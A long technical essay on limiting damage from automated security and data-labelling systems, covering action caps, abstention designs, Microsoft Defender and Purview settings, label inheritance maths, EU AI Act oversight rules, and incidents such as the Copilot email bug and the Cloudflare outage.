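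One weakness of the example is that it treats the whole response as reversible, although the software also froze the server's account, which is a high-impact action under the paper's own definition. Software often carries out such steps together as a playbook. The company should assess each step separately, because one risky step can be missed among several harmless ones.

Lowering the software's authority during maintenance also creates a risk, because an attacker who learns the schedule or can set the maintenance flag faces a slower response. Only a few people should be able to set the flag, and it should apply only to the machines being changed.

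In the other scenario, a server's clock is slightly wrong after maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes no longer match. The software detects a burst of failed logins, classifies it as an attack using stolen passwords, and revokes everyone's credentials. Kang and colleagues would bar the software from doing this by default and require approval from both a SOC supervisor and the person responsible for accounts. Meanwhile, the software could limit the rate of login attempts, require extra proof of identity or block the suspicious sources. These measures would slow a real attack while letting most employees keep working.

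Kang and colleagues applied the SecODD proposal on paper to these two invented incidents. They did not test it in a working SOC, so the passes and failures follow from the scenarios' assumptions. They also say its thresholds, such as having 95% of the required records available, need adjusting for each sector.

### Microsoft's threshold and protected lists

Automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender, which companies already use, has a simpler limit. It acts only when its confidence is at least 99%. Microsoft defines this confidence as the detector's precision, the share of its past detections that were correct. Microsoft judges which were correct by combining the output of its models, signals from several products and the judgement of its experts. New detectors first run in an audit mode, and Microsoft gradually releases only those that meet its requirements.

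The 99% therefore describes a detector's record, not the certainty of a particular verdict, and according to trackr.live, it does not limit the error rate in any one organisation. Suppose an unusual administration tool at the invented company sets off one detector 20 times a year, while real attacks set it off five times. The detector's precision there is 20%, even if it remains above 99% across all of Microsoft's customers.

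The settings Microsoft describes let customers exempt assets from automated responses, but not raise the threshold for those responses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exclude user accounts, groups of machines and network addresses. For each group of machines, a customer can also choose full automation, no automated response, or one of three levels that require approval for some or all remediation. To opt out of the feature entirely, a customer has to open a support case, and still receives the alerts afterwards.

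Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection against serious attacks. The warning is fair, since an attacker who finds out which machines are exempt will prefer to target them. But a protected list is the only one of these limits that works when the software reaches a wrong verdict with high confidence. The blog trackr.live suggests that business managers and the SOC should draw up the list together, and gives the example of an operating theatre tablet that must never lose its connection. Alerts about protected machines should go straight to a person, because otherwise the list creates a blind spot.

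The invented company's list would start with the machines that others depend on, such as the login servers and the server that backs up 400 others. It should also include root certificates and the payroll program. Microsoft's exclusions for attack disruption cover only accounts, machines and addresses, so the company would have to protect files and certificates another way.

### A cap of 50 isolations an hour

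For the 49,000 or so machines that aren't on the protected list, the company can cap the number of automatic actions. Suppose the software may isolate at most 50 machines an hour, and at nine in the morning a faulty update makes it classify every machine as infected. It isolates 50 machines immediately and another 50 each hour. When an analyst opens the case six and a half hours later, 350 machines are offline, and the lost time has cost about $49,000, at $40 for each hour a machine is offline. Without the cap, all 50,000 machines would have gone offline within the first hour, at a cost of about $12 million.

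The same cap can let a real outbreak spread. Suppose malware has infected 200 laptops and the number doubles every half hour, roughly in line with CrowdStrike's average breakout time. Without a cap, software that detects every infected laptop would isolate all 200 at the start. With a cap of 50 an hour, it leaves 150 infected laptops connected, and these become 600 within an hour. It then isolates 50 more, and the remaining 550 become 2,200 by the end of the second hour.

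Whether the software can contain an outbreak depends on how early the outbreak is detected. With a cap of 50, n infected laptops at the start of an hour become 4 × (n − 50) by the end. The outbreak therefore shrinks if n is 66 or less, though slowly near that limit, and grows if n is 67 or more. A cap of ten would limit the false alarm to 70 machines, but the software could then contain outbreaks of at most 13 laptops.

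The response when the software reaches the cap therefore matters more than the exact number. Without someone on call, a cap mostly limits the damage from false alarms but lets real outbreaks spread further. If reaching the cap also pages someone on call, who decides within ten minutes whether to lift it, the false alarm takes 50 machines offline for ten minutes and the outbreak grows from 150 laptops to about 189.

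A company that isolates 100 laptops in a normal month will rarely reach 50 in an hour, so a cap at that level would seldom require a call for approval. The company should set separate caps for servers and administrator accounts, because losing 50 servers is far worse than losing 50 laptops. Separate caps also make it harder for an attacker to use up the allowance with false alarms on unimportant machines before attacking an important one.

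A circuit breaker is stricter than a cap because it halts automatic action until a person restarts it. The company might set one to trip when a single detection rule causes most of the isolations in a ten-minute period, or when analysts have reversed three of the last ten actions. The first condition reacts faster, but a real outbreak of one malware family can also trip the breaker. The second is better evidence of a fault, but it works only if analysts review actions promptly.

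### Abstaining when most of the fleet looks infected

Caps and breakers limit the number of actions, whatever the reasons for them. Software can also be designed to check its evidence and abstain from a decision. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes the most detailed design of this kind, CoreSec, which finds the cause of network faults in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. CoreSec is not a security tool, but Gaikwad and Pandey suggest that sorting security alerts is a similar problem.

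Azure's earlier system weighted every sign of trouble and identified the component with the highest total as the cause. A large network always has some faulty cables and restarting switches, so the system identified a cause even when the network wasn't responsible for the problem. Between 18% and 22% of its findings were wrong.

CoreSec gives each source of evidence one of four roles. If a *requisite* source is missing or out of date, CoreSec abstains immediately. If any *required* source does not support the finding, CoreSec abstains at the end. A *sufficient* source can decide the case alone, and an *optional* one only adds support. For a cable between a server and its switch, for example, the signal showing whether the cable still carries a connection is requisite, while a count of transmission errors is required but cannot decide the case.

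CoreSec also looks for causes that many failures share. If at least two-thirds of the switches below a larger switch look unhealthy, it attributes the fault to the larger switch instead of the individual ones. If a problem spans several clusters or a whole data centre, it abstains, suppresses automatic repairs, and sends the on-call engineers a summary of which sources were missing and which components showed partial signs of trouble. Engineers told Gaikwad and Pandey that they prefer this to a confident wrong answer, which takes them 20 minutes to disprove.

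The invented company could apply the same reasoning to the payroll program. If most of the machines that installed this morning's update report the same program as malicious, the most likely common cause is the update. The software should then stop isolating machines and report the update. It could also stop isolating them whenever more than 1% of the fleet, or 500 machines, appears infected within an hour. A verdict that depends on the central update should never be enough to isolate a machine, because every machine would then act on the same mistake.

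A system's past findings can also return to it as seemingly independent evidence. Early versions of CoreSec used health reports from neighbouring services, until the engineers noticed that some of those reports were based on CoreSec's own findings. Once CoreSec had identified a switch as faulty, the reports made it more likely to identify the same switch again, and this sometimes hid unrelated faults for hours. The same feedback loop can occur in security software that reads incident records.

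Over three years, CoreSec processed more than 700,000 incidents. Gaikwad and Pandey report that fewer than 1% of its findings were wrong and that the share of cases in which it abstained has fallen from 10% to 1.5%. Missing data caused about 60% of the abstentions, conflicting evidence 39%, and very large events 1%. Wrongly triggered repairs fell by 80%.

These results are encouraging but less exact than they look. Gaikwad and Pandey acknowledge that the engineers who established the true causes could see CoreSec's answers, which may have influenced them. The paper also reports about four wrong attributions a year but about 700 wrongly triggered repairs, which is hard to reconcile. Its counts for the old system seem to be the earlier error rates multiplied by the new number of incidents, and Gaikwad and Pandey have not yet run both systems on the same cases.

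A more serious difficulty in using the design for security is that attackers, unlike faulty switches, can adapt to the software that monitors them. An attacker who controls a company's central administration tools can start ransomware on thousands of machines at once, and a rule that abstains from acting on large events would leave it running. The company could reduce this risk by letting evidence from elsewhere override the abstention. For example, if the file servers also record bulk encryption and no migration is planned, a faulty detection update is unlikely to explain the alerts.

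### Whether to let software act first

The case for acting without approval rests on speed. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker's server. Defender raised its first serious alerts at 09:23:20, triggered isolation of the machine 102 seconds later, and completed it in another 26 seconds. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity. Few analysts could have opened the case in those 128 seconds, let alone reached a decision. If the verdict had been wrong, one person would have temporarily lost a connection that Defender restores automatically.

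Microsoft chose this example to promote the feature, and nobody knows what the attacker would have done next. The employee opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attack may have gone unnoticed for most of an hour before the 128 seconds began. The two detection engines that Microsoft calls independent were both parts of Defender and monitored the same activity on the same machine.

Fenigshtein reports that on important servers, taking a machine's role into account let Defender stop attacks several days earlier in 40% of the incidents where it acted. In another 40%, it acted on signals it would previously have missed. Fenigshtein doesn't say how many incidents there were or how often Defender restricted something harmless. One customer ran Defender on some domain controllers and a competitor's product on others. According to Microsoft, attackers encrypted only those running the competitor's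 product.

The case against automatic containment is that attackers can deliberately provoke a wrong verdict. A company can estimate how many accidental mistakes to expect, but an intruder who knows what triggers containment can imitate that behaviour under other people's accounts, causing the company's own software to contain legitimate users. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a SANS Institute warning that an attacker could, in certain conditions, use the new function to disable all user accounts. High precision in the past offers little protection against this, because it reflects a time when attackers were not trying to trigger the software.

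The need for speed is a convincing reason to let software isolate a single laptop without approval. Provoked verdicts are a more serious concern for accounts, especially when an action affects many at once, because one trick can lock out the people who would have to repair the damage. A company can let software isolate laptops immediately, up to a set number, and require approval for bulk changes to accounts.

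### What guidance and the EU AI Act require

Public guidance offers little help with such decisions. Kang and colleagues examined frameworks from NIST (the American standards institute) and ISO (the international standards body), and Korean law and guidance. They found general principles for risk management, logging and incident response, but no rules on whether software may take a particular containment action at a particular moment.

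*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The article does not require approval before every action. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context, so review after the action can be enough. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

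The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for this problem unevenly between AI providers and the organisations that use their systems. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on the article for high-risk systems.

Purely defensive tools mostly fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the water or electricity supply. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intrusions,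 and places it outside the category.

That system only alerts staff, however, and works separately from the equipment that controls the grid. The example does not cover a security tool that can disconnect that equipment by itself. The same page classifies a system as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdown, so a product that combines both functions could be classified either way.

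A tool can also become high-risk as part of a regulated product, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The European Commission's draft guidance on such products lists cybersecurity systems among those that may be covered, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026). The Commission describes the examples in its draft guidelines as incomplete and open to change. A security product that also evaluates employees' behaviour needs a separate assessment, because the Act also regulates high-risk systems in employment.

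Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, so adding an approval step where a person makes the final decision does not take it out of the high-risk category. The obligations for listed uses such as critical infrastructure begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

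## How to keep a wrong data label from spreading

When security software isolates a laptop, the effect is immediate, but a wrong data label may have no effect for months, until someone opens, sends or searches for the file. By then, people may have made dozens of copies with the same label.

### What a label sets in motion

A label restricts nothing by itself, so Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check which usage rights the label grants and whether a DLP rule covers Copilot before they promise the legal department that Copilot cannot read a file. According to Bertram, information can still leak through citations, titles and files that users upload into a prompt, even with a DLP rule in place.

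In databases, a label is usually a tag on a table or column. Classmethod's *[New Feature] Tried out Snowflake-provided tags now in public preview* shows how to link a sensitivity tag to a masking policy in Snowflake, a cloud database. The database automatically hides the values in a tagged column from people without permission to see them.

According to Microsoft, a document can have one sensitivity label and one retention label. The two are separate, so one can be wrong while the other is right. The table shows what happens when a label is stricter or laxer than it should be.

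| What acts on the label | Label too high | Label too low or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Colleagues cannot open the file | Anyone who obtains the file can read it |
| Masking | Reports show blanks instead of figures | Analysts see salaries and tax numbers |
| DLP | A legitimate email to a customer does not go out | A sensitive file leaves the company |
| AI assistant | Answers leave out the file | Answers can quote it to anyone with access |
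| Retention | The company keeps data longer than it may | The company deletes records it needs |

Employees who run into a wrong label need somewhere to report it. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) describes a change that lets administrators add their own link to the message that appears when DLP blocks Copilot from using content. A company could point that link to a form for reporting wrong labels.

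The errors in the right-hand column rarely produce a complaint. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 75% of Organizations Experience Microsoft 365 Governance Issues* reports on ShareGate's surveys of nearly 1,800 IT professionals. Two-thirds said teams learn of incidents only afterwards, through quarterly audits or user complaints, and 29% said an AI tool had already surfaced internal data it should not have had access to. ShareGate sells governance software and so has an interest in alarming figures, but late discovery is plausible when nobody complains.

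AI assistants probably shorten the time before a missing label does harm. Employees could already find a badly shared redundancy plan by chance, but few people search thousands of folders. According to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Copilot can retrieve whatever the user has permission to open, including files exposed by outdated sharing settings. The earlier estimate was that an unlabelled payroll file had a 1% chance per day of reaching the wrong person, but the chance could be much higher with an assistant that searches everything.

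Microsoft offers some protection for files without labels. SharePoint can treat new files as sensitive by default, so guests cannot open them until at least one DLP policy has scanned them. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) reports a planned DLP control, expected in January 2027, that would keep unlabeled sensitive content out of answers from Microsoft's Cowork assistant. The control depends on an earlier classification, so it would not help with a file the classifier missed.

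### Errors among 20 million files

Suppose the invented company has 20 million files, of which 2%, or 400,000, are sensitive. Its classifier finds 98% of the sensitive files (its recall) and wrongly labels 1% of the ordinary ones as confidential. It therefore labels 392,000 sensitive files correctly, misses 8,000, and mislabels 196,000 of the 19.6 million ordinary files. A third of its 588,000 confidential labels are wrong because, as with security alerts, the base rate is low.

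Raising the classifier's threshold produces fewer wrong labels but misses more sensitive files. Suppose a stricter setting wrongly labels only 0.1% of ordinary files but finds only 90% of sensitive ones. The company then has 19,600 wrong labels instead of 196,000, but 40,000 missed files instead of 8,000. Because the stricter setting avoids 176,400 wrong labels and adds 32,000 missed files, it is better only if a missed file costs the company less than about 5.5 times as much as a wrong label. A missed payroll file probably costs far more than that, while a missed file of old meeting notes may cost less.

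The share of wrong labels also varies greatly between departments. With the original setting, if 60% of the files on the payroll site are sensitive, more than 99% of the labels there are correct. If one file in a thousand is sensitive on the training site, which stores the handout with the specimen tax number, 9% of the labels there are correct. A company that looked only at the overall figure of two-thirds might reject a rule that works well for payroll or approve one that makes the training site unusable.

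### How labels pass to copies and derived data

Label inheritance is the rule that a copy or derived dataset takes the label of its source. It keeps a salary table protected when someone copies it, but it also spreads labeling mistakes. If each table feeds three others for three generations, one wrong label on the first table reaches 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 tables, including the original.

If the label is too low, the same data is now exposed in 40 tables, possibly to 40 different groups of people. If there is an independent 1% chance each day that an unauthorised person opens any given table, the chance that someone unauthorised opens at least one of the 40 on a given day is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%.

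Errors also accumulate when a table combines several sources. The usual rule is to take the highest label among them. If a table has 20 ordinary sources and each has an independent 1% chance of a label that is too high, the table's label is wrong with a probability of

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%.

If a further table combines 20 such tables, all with different sources, the probability rises to 1 − 0.99^400, or 98%, so almost every such table is labeled confidential after two generations. The rule also makes labels that are too low rarer, because a table with two sensitive sources stays protected if the classifier found either one. Taking the highest label is therefore a reasonable choice for a company that mainly fears leaks, but the company needs a way to lower labels again.

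These figures assume that errors are independent. If one faulty rule mislabels all 20 sources together, the table is wrong 1% of the time instead of 18%, but many other tables are wrong at the same time.

Microsoft 365 Copilot has followed the same rule since a release on 1 July 2026, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026), so the files it generates inherit the highest label among the data used. Kusenberg tested this with fictional documents about an acquisition, and the resulting Word report was labelled "Highly Confidential" without anyone choosing a label. At the invented company, where 1% of ordinary files have a wrong label, a Copilot report based on 20 ordinary files would have the same 18% chance of getting a wrong label.

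As Kusenberg points out, inheritance classifies a document by where its contents came from, without a new judgement of the contents. It can therefore give a document the wrong label even when every source has the right one. For example, a table that counts employees per department may inherit the "confidential" label from the salary table it draws on, even though it contains no salaries.

Email can spread a label's effects from one attachment to others. If an attachment matches a rule, Purview labels the whole message. If that label applies encryption, Purview also encrypts the unprotected Office files attached to the message. A sample tax number in one attachment could therefore make several unrelated documents unreadable to the recipient.

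### Tag propagation in Snowflake

Snowflake calls this kind of inheritance propagation, and an administrator can switch it on for each tag. According to Snowflake's *May 14, 2025 — Data Governance release notes* (2025), a tag can pass from its source to an object that depends on it, such as a view (a stored query that shows data from a table), or to another table when someone moves data into it.

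Snowflake updates the tags on dependent objects when the source's tag changes, so correcting a table's tag also corrects the tags on the views built on it. A table filled with copied data is a separate object, and a company using Snowflake should test whether a correction reaches it before relying on that.

Snowflake's *Automatic tag propagation with user-defined tags* describes three ways to resolve a conflict when several sources have different values for the same tag. By default, Snowflake replaces the value with "CONFLICT". The administrator can instead choose another fixed value, such as "HIGHLY CONFIDENTIAL", or rank the permitted values to determine which one applies.

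The default value, "CONFLICT", makes the problem visible, but a rule that masks columns marked "confidential" may not mask a column marked "CONFLICT". Changing the default to "HIGHLY CONFIDENTIAL" protects the data but locks people out whenever two ordinary sources disagree, such as when one is "public" and the other "internal". Ranking the values avoids both problems if the ranking is sensible.

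Since July 2025, administrators have been able to record these conflicts in an event table and set alerts on them, according to Snowflake's *Jul 16, 2025* (2025). A sudden rise in conflicts after a new classification rule would be a good sign that the rule is wrong. The event table won't show errors where the sources agree on the same wrong value.

Snowflake's Enterprise edition and above also provide a tag that stops future tag propagation to an object. The company could put it on the table of employee counts after checking that the table contains no salaries. But if someone later adds a salary column, no tag will propagate with the data, so the exemption should have an owner and an expiry date.

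A column inherits its table's tag value, but a person can replace that value by setting the column's tag by hand. Snowflake's *Tag inheritance* notes that propagation and automatic classification also overwrite inherited values, so a classifier's mistake can replace a correct one.

A wrong label can spread further when products are connected. DataHub, a catalogue of an organisation's data, can send its tags to Snowflake. It sends all of them unless the administrator selects particular ones, and it can also apply them to existing tables. Someone who accepts the default while trying out one tag may change every table in the catalogue.

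### Simulation and daily limits in Purview

In Purview, a central labelling policy cannot change any file until it has run at least one simulation. The simulation can take 12 hours and lists the files that the policy would have labelled. An administrator can inspect them, adjust the rule and run the simulation again.

This is the best brake in the product, but it has gaps:

- An administrator can set the policy to turn on by itself if nobody edits it for seven days. A policy can then go live without anyone having looked at the results.
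- Viewing the contents of matched files requires a special role, which even global administrators lack by default. Without it, a reviewer sees a file's name but can't tell whether the tax number in it is real.
- Each simulation covers one policy. If a second policy affects the same files, the final labels may differ from the simulated ones.
- Email results are unreliable because the policy acts on messages in transit, and next week's messages will be different.

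Purview also does not turn on a policy whose simulation matches more than 4 million files. At the invented company, this limit would stop only a rule that matched more than a fifth of all files. It would not stop the classifier with 196,000 wrong labels, which matches only 588,000 files.

The daily limit on automatic labelling used to slow such a rule down. An apparently older page, Microsoft's *Apply sensitivity labels automatically*, gives a limit of 25,000 files a day for each organisation. The limit was 100,000 by 2026, and Microsoft has announced an increase to 500,000. Collab365's *Microsoft quintuples daily auto-labeling capacity for SharePoint and OneDrive files* lists general release as planned for October 2026. The table assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly among the 588,000 files.

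| Daily limit | Wrong labels after one day | Wrong labels after two days | Time to label every match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 files | 8,300 | 16,700 | 24 days |
| 100,000 files | 33,300 | 66,700 | 6 days |
| 500,000 files | 166,700 | 196,000 | 28 hours |

With the older limits, a complaint on the first day could still prevent most of the damage. At 500,000 files a day, the policy will have finished before many employees have opened an affected file. Microsoft's progress figures won't help much either, because the main page updates them only every 48 hours, although the activity log is more current.

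The increase also protects files faster, as Microsoft says. At 25,000 files a day, some of the 392,000 sensitive files would have remained unprotected for more than three weeks. The limit was a poor safeguard because it slowed correct and incorrect labels equally. A company can contain errors better by naming the sites a policy covers and adding more as the results come in. Microsoft reports that some early users of its simulation for retention labels started with a single document library, then expanded to several sites and later to employees' personal storage.

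Documentation can lag behind such changes. Microsoft announced the 500,000 limit on 27 August 2026, but the South African company Braintree noticed that Microsoft's technical page, updated two weeks earlier, still gave 100,000. Anyone who relied on the lower figure as a safety margin would have overestimated how long they had to stop a bad policy.

Wrong labels are harder to correct than to prevent, partly because of Purview's rules of precedence. An automatic policy can replace a lower label that another policy applied, but not a higher one. If a faulty rule marks the training handouts "Highly Confidential", a corrected rule can't lower the label to "Internal". A corrected detection pattern may also miss the handouts, because custom patterns apply only to content created or changed after the pattern's last update. Microsoft recommends a separate scan to classify old files.

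According to Microsoft's *Override manually applied labels and Remove labels with Auto-labeling*, an option to replace or remove existing labels is scheduled for April 2026. A company can use it to clean up after a bad rule, but removing a label that applies encryption also removes the encryption. A removal rule that is too broad would therefore expose sensitive files without prompting any complaints.

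### Copilot and the confidential emails

The known large failures in this area provide little evidence about trained classifiers. In the five cases described here, the confirmed causes are software faults, keyword rules and human mistakes. The cases are still useful because a model's label would have passed through the same systems.

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails that were correctly labelled "Confidential", although customers had DLP rules to prevent it. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected.

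Customers reported the fault on 21 January, Microsoft's advisory dates from 3 February, and a fix was rolling out by 10 February. According to TechInformed, Microsoft said on 20 February that the fix had reached most affected environments. Microsoft has not disclosed when the fault began, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is plausible because the affected emails were the user's own, and the harm was probably much smaller than from a leak between employees. But Copilot still processed emails that customers had excluded from all AI processing.

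Testing the action a label triggers would have revealed the problem, while counting correctly labelled emails would not. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros describes a test that takes a few minutes, in which someone sends a message about an invented project with the "Confidential" label, then asks Copilot about the project. When the DLP rule works, Copilot replies that it found a reference but cannot disclose the contents. The invented company could put such a message in every type of folder and ask Copilot about each one daily. It should run similar daily tests of encryption, masking and email blocks.

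### The Pentagon's keyword search

On 26 February 2025, the Pentagon gave the American armed forces a week to remove online content that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Copp, Baldor and Vineys (2025), in *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge*, examined a database of the images marked for removal. It included photographs of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, apparently because of the word "gay". Pictures of a dredging project were also marked, seemingly because an engineer in them had the surname Gay, and so was a photograph of biologists who recorded the weight, size and gender of fish.

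Some of the 26,000 images stayed online, and many of the removals were intended. The mistakes came from treating the presence of a word as proof of a topic. A CNN report carried by KVIA lists "historic", "respect" and "values" among the search terms, which could match almost anything on a military website.

MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025) reports that officials told the Associated Press that a program searched for keywords and labeled each matching page by adding "DEI" to its web address, which led to the page's removal.

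Accounts of the cause differ. The Pentagon's spokesman blamed "AI tools and other software", and the officials also spoke of artificial intelligence, but they described a keyword search. OutKick's *Jackie Robinson Web Page Purge Due To Human Error* cites one unnamed official who said employees did the flagging and software only removed the marked pages. Both methods may have been in use, since many units did the work. No public evidence shows that a trained model made the decisions, and the pattern of errors fits a simple word list.

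Human reviewers didn't correct the list's mistakes because doing so seemed risky. Officials said that staff were confused about the criteria and removed content when in doubt, since leaving up a forbidden post could get a commander fired, while removing a harmless one seemed safe. A company that punishes leaks but not unnecessary restrictions gives its reviewers the same reason to restrict too much.

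The Defense Department acknowledged that it had archived some content by mistake and was reviewing it. Restoring the content was difficult because each unit was responsible for preserving its own images, and many workers had saved only screenshots. Officials warned that much of the material might be lost for good. Hiding the pages but leaving the files in place would have removed the content from public view and still allowed the department to restore all of it.

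### Retention rules that deleted too much

In August 2020, an administrator at the accounting firm KPMG tried to remove one person from a retention policy for Microsoft Teams but mistakenly applied the policy to the whole company, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *When a Teams Retention Policy Goes Bad and Data Disappears* (2020) explains. The software then enforced the policy as configured. It erased the personal chats of 145,000 users, and Microsoft could not recover them, according to MSPoweruser.

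JPMorgan lost records because its archiving vendor had not applied the default retention setting to one email domain, according to the regulator's order, which NBC Chicago quotes. In June 2019, employees troubleshooting a project to delete very old messages ran deletion tasks on emails from early 2018. They believed the vendor had marked all recent messages so that nobody could permanently delete them before the legal retention period ended.

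NYU's *In the Matter of J. P. Morgan Securities LLC* records that the tasks deleted about 47 million messages from 8,700 mailboxes. Only messages under an explicit legal hold survived in that domain and period, according to Global Relay's *SEC says JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million emails*. Nobody noticed the deletions until October. Financial Planning's *JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million records, SEC alleges* reports that the bank paid a $4 million fine and could not produce documents for twelve investigations.

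The vendor had assured the employees in writing that the setting was in place. They would have discovered that it wasn't if they had tried to delete a few test messages from each domain.

On 9 January 2021, a deletion job on the UK's Police National Computer wrongly erased the records of 112,697 people. The Home Office's *Independent Review Summary of Lessons Learned Report* (2021) traces this to one human coding error and inadequate testing. The damage spread to connected databases, which lost 26,329 DNA records and 195 full sets of fingerprints. According to evidence to the UK Parliament, the same incident also left in place some data that the police should have deleted.

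All the deleted records were recoverable, but restoring them took 15 weeks. The teams responsible for fingerprints and DNA noticed the problem first. The review found it unclear when the computer's own team would have learned of the problem without them.

The job had run in November 2020 and scheduled the deletions for January. The police had several weeks to check the list, but nobody did, so the delay made no difference. One of the review's recommendations was to suspend a process automatically when it exceeds a set number of deletions.

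### Introducing a labelling rule

The invented company first simulates the rule on all 20 million files, with automatic activation switched off. If a hand-checked random sample suggests that about 400,000 files are sensitive and the rule matches 588,000, at least 188,000 or so of the matches must be wrong.

Reviewers then read a sample of the matches for each label from each source, such as 100 "Confidential" files from payroll and 100 from training. A single random sample of 300 files would show that about a third of the labels are wrong, but it might include only a handful of training files. Separate samples show where the errors are, so the company can turn the rule on for payroll and fix it for training.

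The company can find missed files with less reading if it searches where sensitive files are likely. The 8,000 missed files are among 19.4 million unlabelled ones, or about one in 2,400, so the company would have to read about 7,300 random files to have a 95% chance of finding even one. If 4,000 of the missed files are among 200,000 unlabelled files on the payroll and legal sites, reading 150 random files from those sites gives the same chance.

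After these checks, the company turns on the label's consequences in stages, starting with those that are easiest to undo. For the first two weeks, the label only adds a log entry and a warning when someone emails the file outside the company. The company then adds blocks that users can override by giving a reason, excludes labeled files from Copilot, and masks data while leaving the original intact. It adds encryption after that, because an encrypted file already sent to a customer is hard to repair. In Purview, a label with encryption encrypts the file immediately, so the trial needs a version of the label without encryption.

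This order leaves sensitive files weakly protected during the trial. For payroll, where 99% of the labels are correct and a leak would be serious, the company can reasonably skip the early stages.

Deletion always comes last, after the software has hidden the files for 30 days. During that time, the files' owners receive a list of them, someone checks a sample, and a second person compares the number of files with a normal month's total. If the company usually deletes 20,000 files a month and a new rule selects 300,000, the job stops until someone explains the difference. The delay can't be indefinite, because privacy law may require the company to delete personal data, and hidden files can still leak.

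For every label, the company also records who or what applied it, the version of the rule or model used, the source if the label was inherited, and the time. Purview's labelling policies don't change a file's modification date, so the company can't use that date to find the files a faulty policy labelled. Microsoft's *Auto-labeling per-policy coverage report* announces a report of labelled, pending and failed files for each policy, but the report counts wrongly labelled files as labelled.

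Without such a record, the company cannot tell the 196,000 wrong labels from the 392,000 correct ones, and removing all the labels would expose every sensitive file the classifier had found. The record lets the company select the labels that one version of one rule applied on the training site and find every table that inherited them. Some of those tables will have other sources that are confidential, so the company should recalculate each table's label from its remaining sources before lowering it.

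## How to release a new model or detection rule in stages

A staged release sends a change to a small group of machines first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. This slows the release, so the invented company has to decide how much delay to accept. It can spend weeks introducing a labelling rule, because most of its files will be no more dangerous next month than today. But a rule against new malware becomes less useful by the hour, so vendors often send detection content to every customer as soon as it is ready.

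### Why detection content goes everywhere at once

Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes two kinds of Defender update. Software and drivers change once a month, after weeks of testing and a gradual release. Detection updates can go out several times a day, which Microsoft says is too often for the same process. It still tests them and sends them to its own machines first, but on a faster schedule.

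Releasing a detection rule quickly shortens the time in which attackers can use a new method undetected. Elastic, a security vendor, describes attacks in which criminals install a genuine, signed driver with a known flaw and use it to disable the security software. These attacks depend on the delay between when the flaw is made public and when the vendor releases a rule against the driver. Elastic now generates such rules automatically from three public sources and deploys them instantly. One of those sources, Microsoft's driver blocklist, disrupted legitimate backup software in April 2026. Instant deployment spreads this kind of damage as quickly as it spreads protection.

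### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. According to Cloudflare (2025), a machine-learning model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers use the scores to decide which bots to allow on their sites. The model relies on a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make a prediction. At the time, it used about 60 features. A database query rebuilt the file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to its whole network to keep up with bots that change their behaviour.

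At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare changed the permissions on that database. Users query the data through tables in a database called "default", which fetch their contents from underlying tables in another called "r0". The change let users see the descriptions of the underlying tables as well. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. After the change, it returned the columns from "r0" as well as those from "default", so the new file contained many duplicate features.

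Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes requests on to websites, reserved memory for at most 200 features. That left plenty of room for 60, but the new file had more than 200. Cloudflare also says that the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit its other figures, because doubling 60 features gives only 120 and the number must have more than tripled to exceed the limit.

Customers were moving from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. The new version, FL2, detected that the file was too large but couldn't handle the error, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page. The old version, FL, kept running but incorrectly gave all traffic a score of zero, so customers with rules that blocked bots blocked people as well. Customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. An alarm that counted only error pages would have missed the failure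 on FL.

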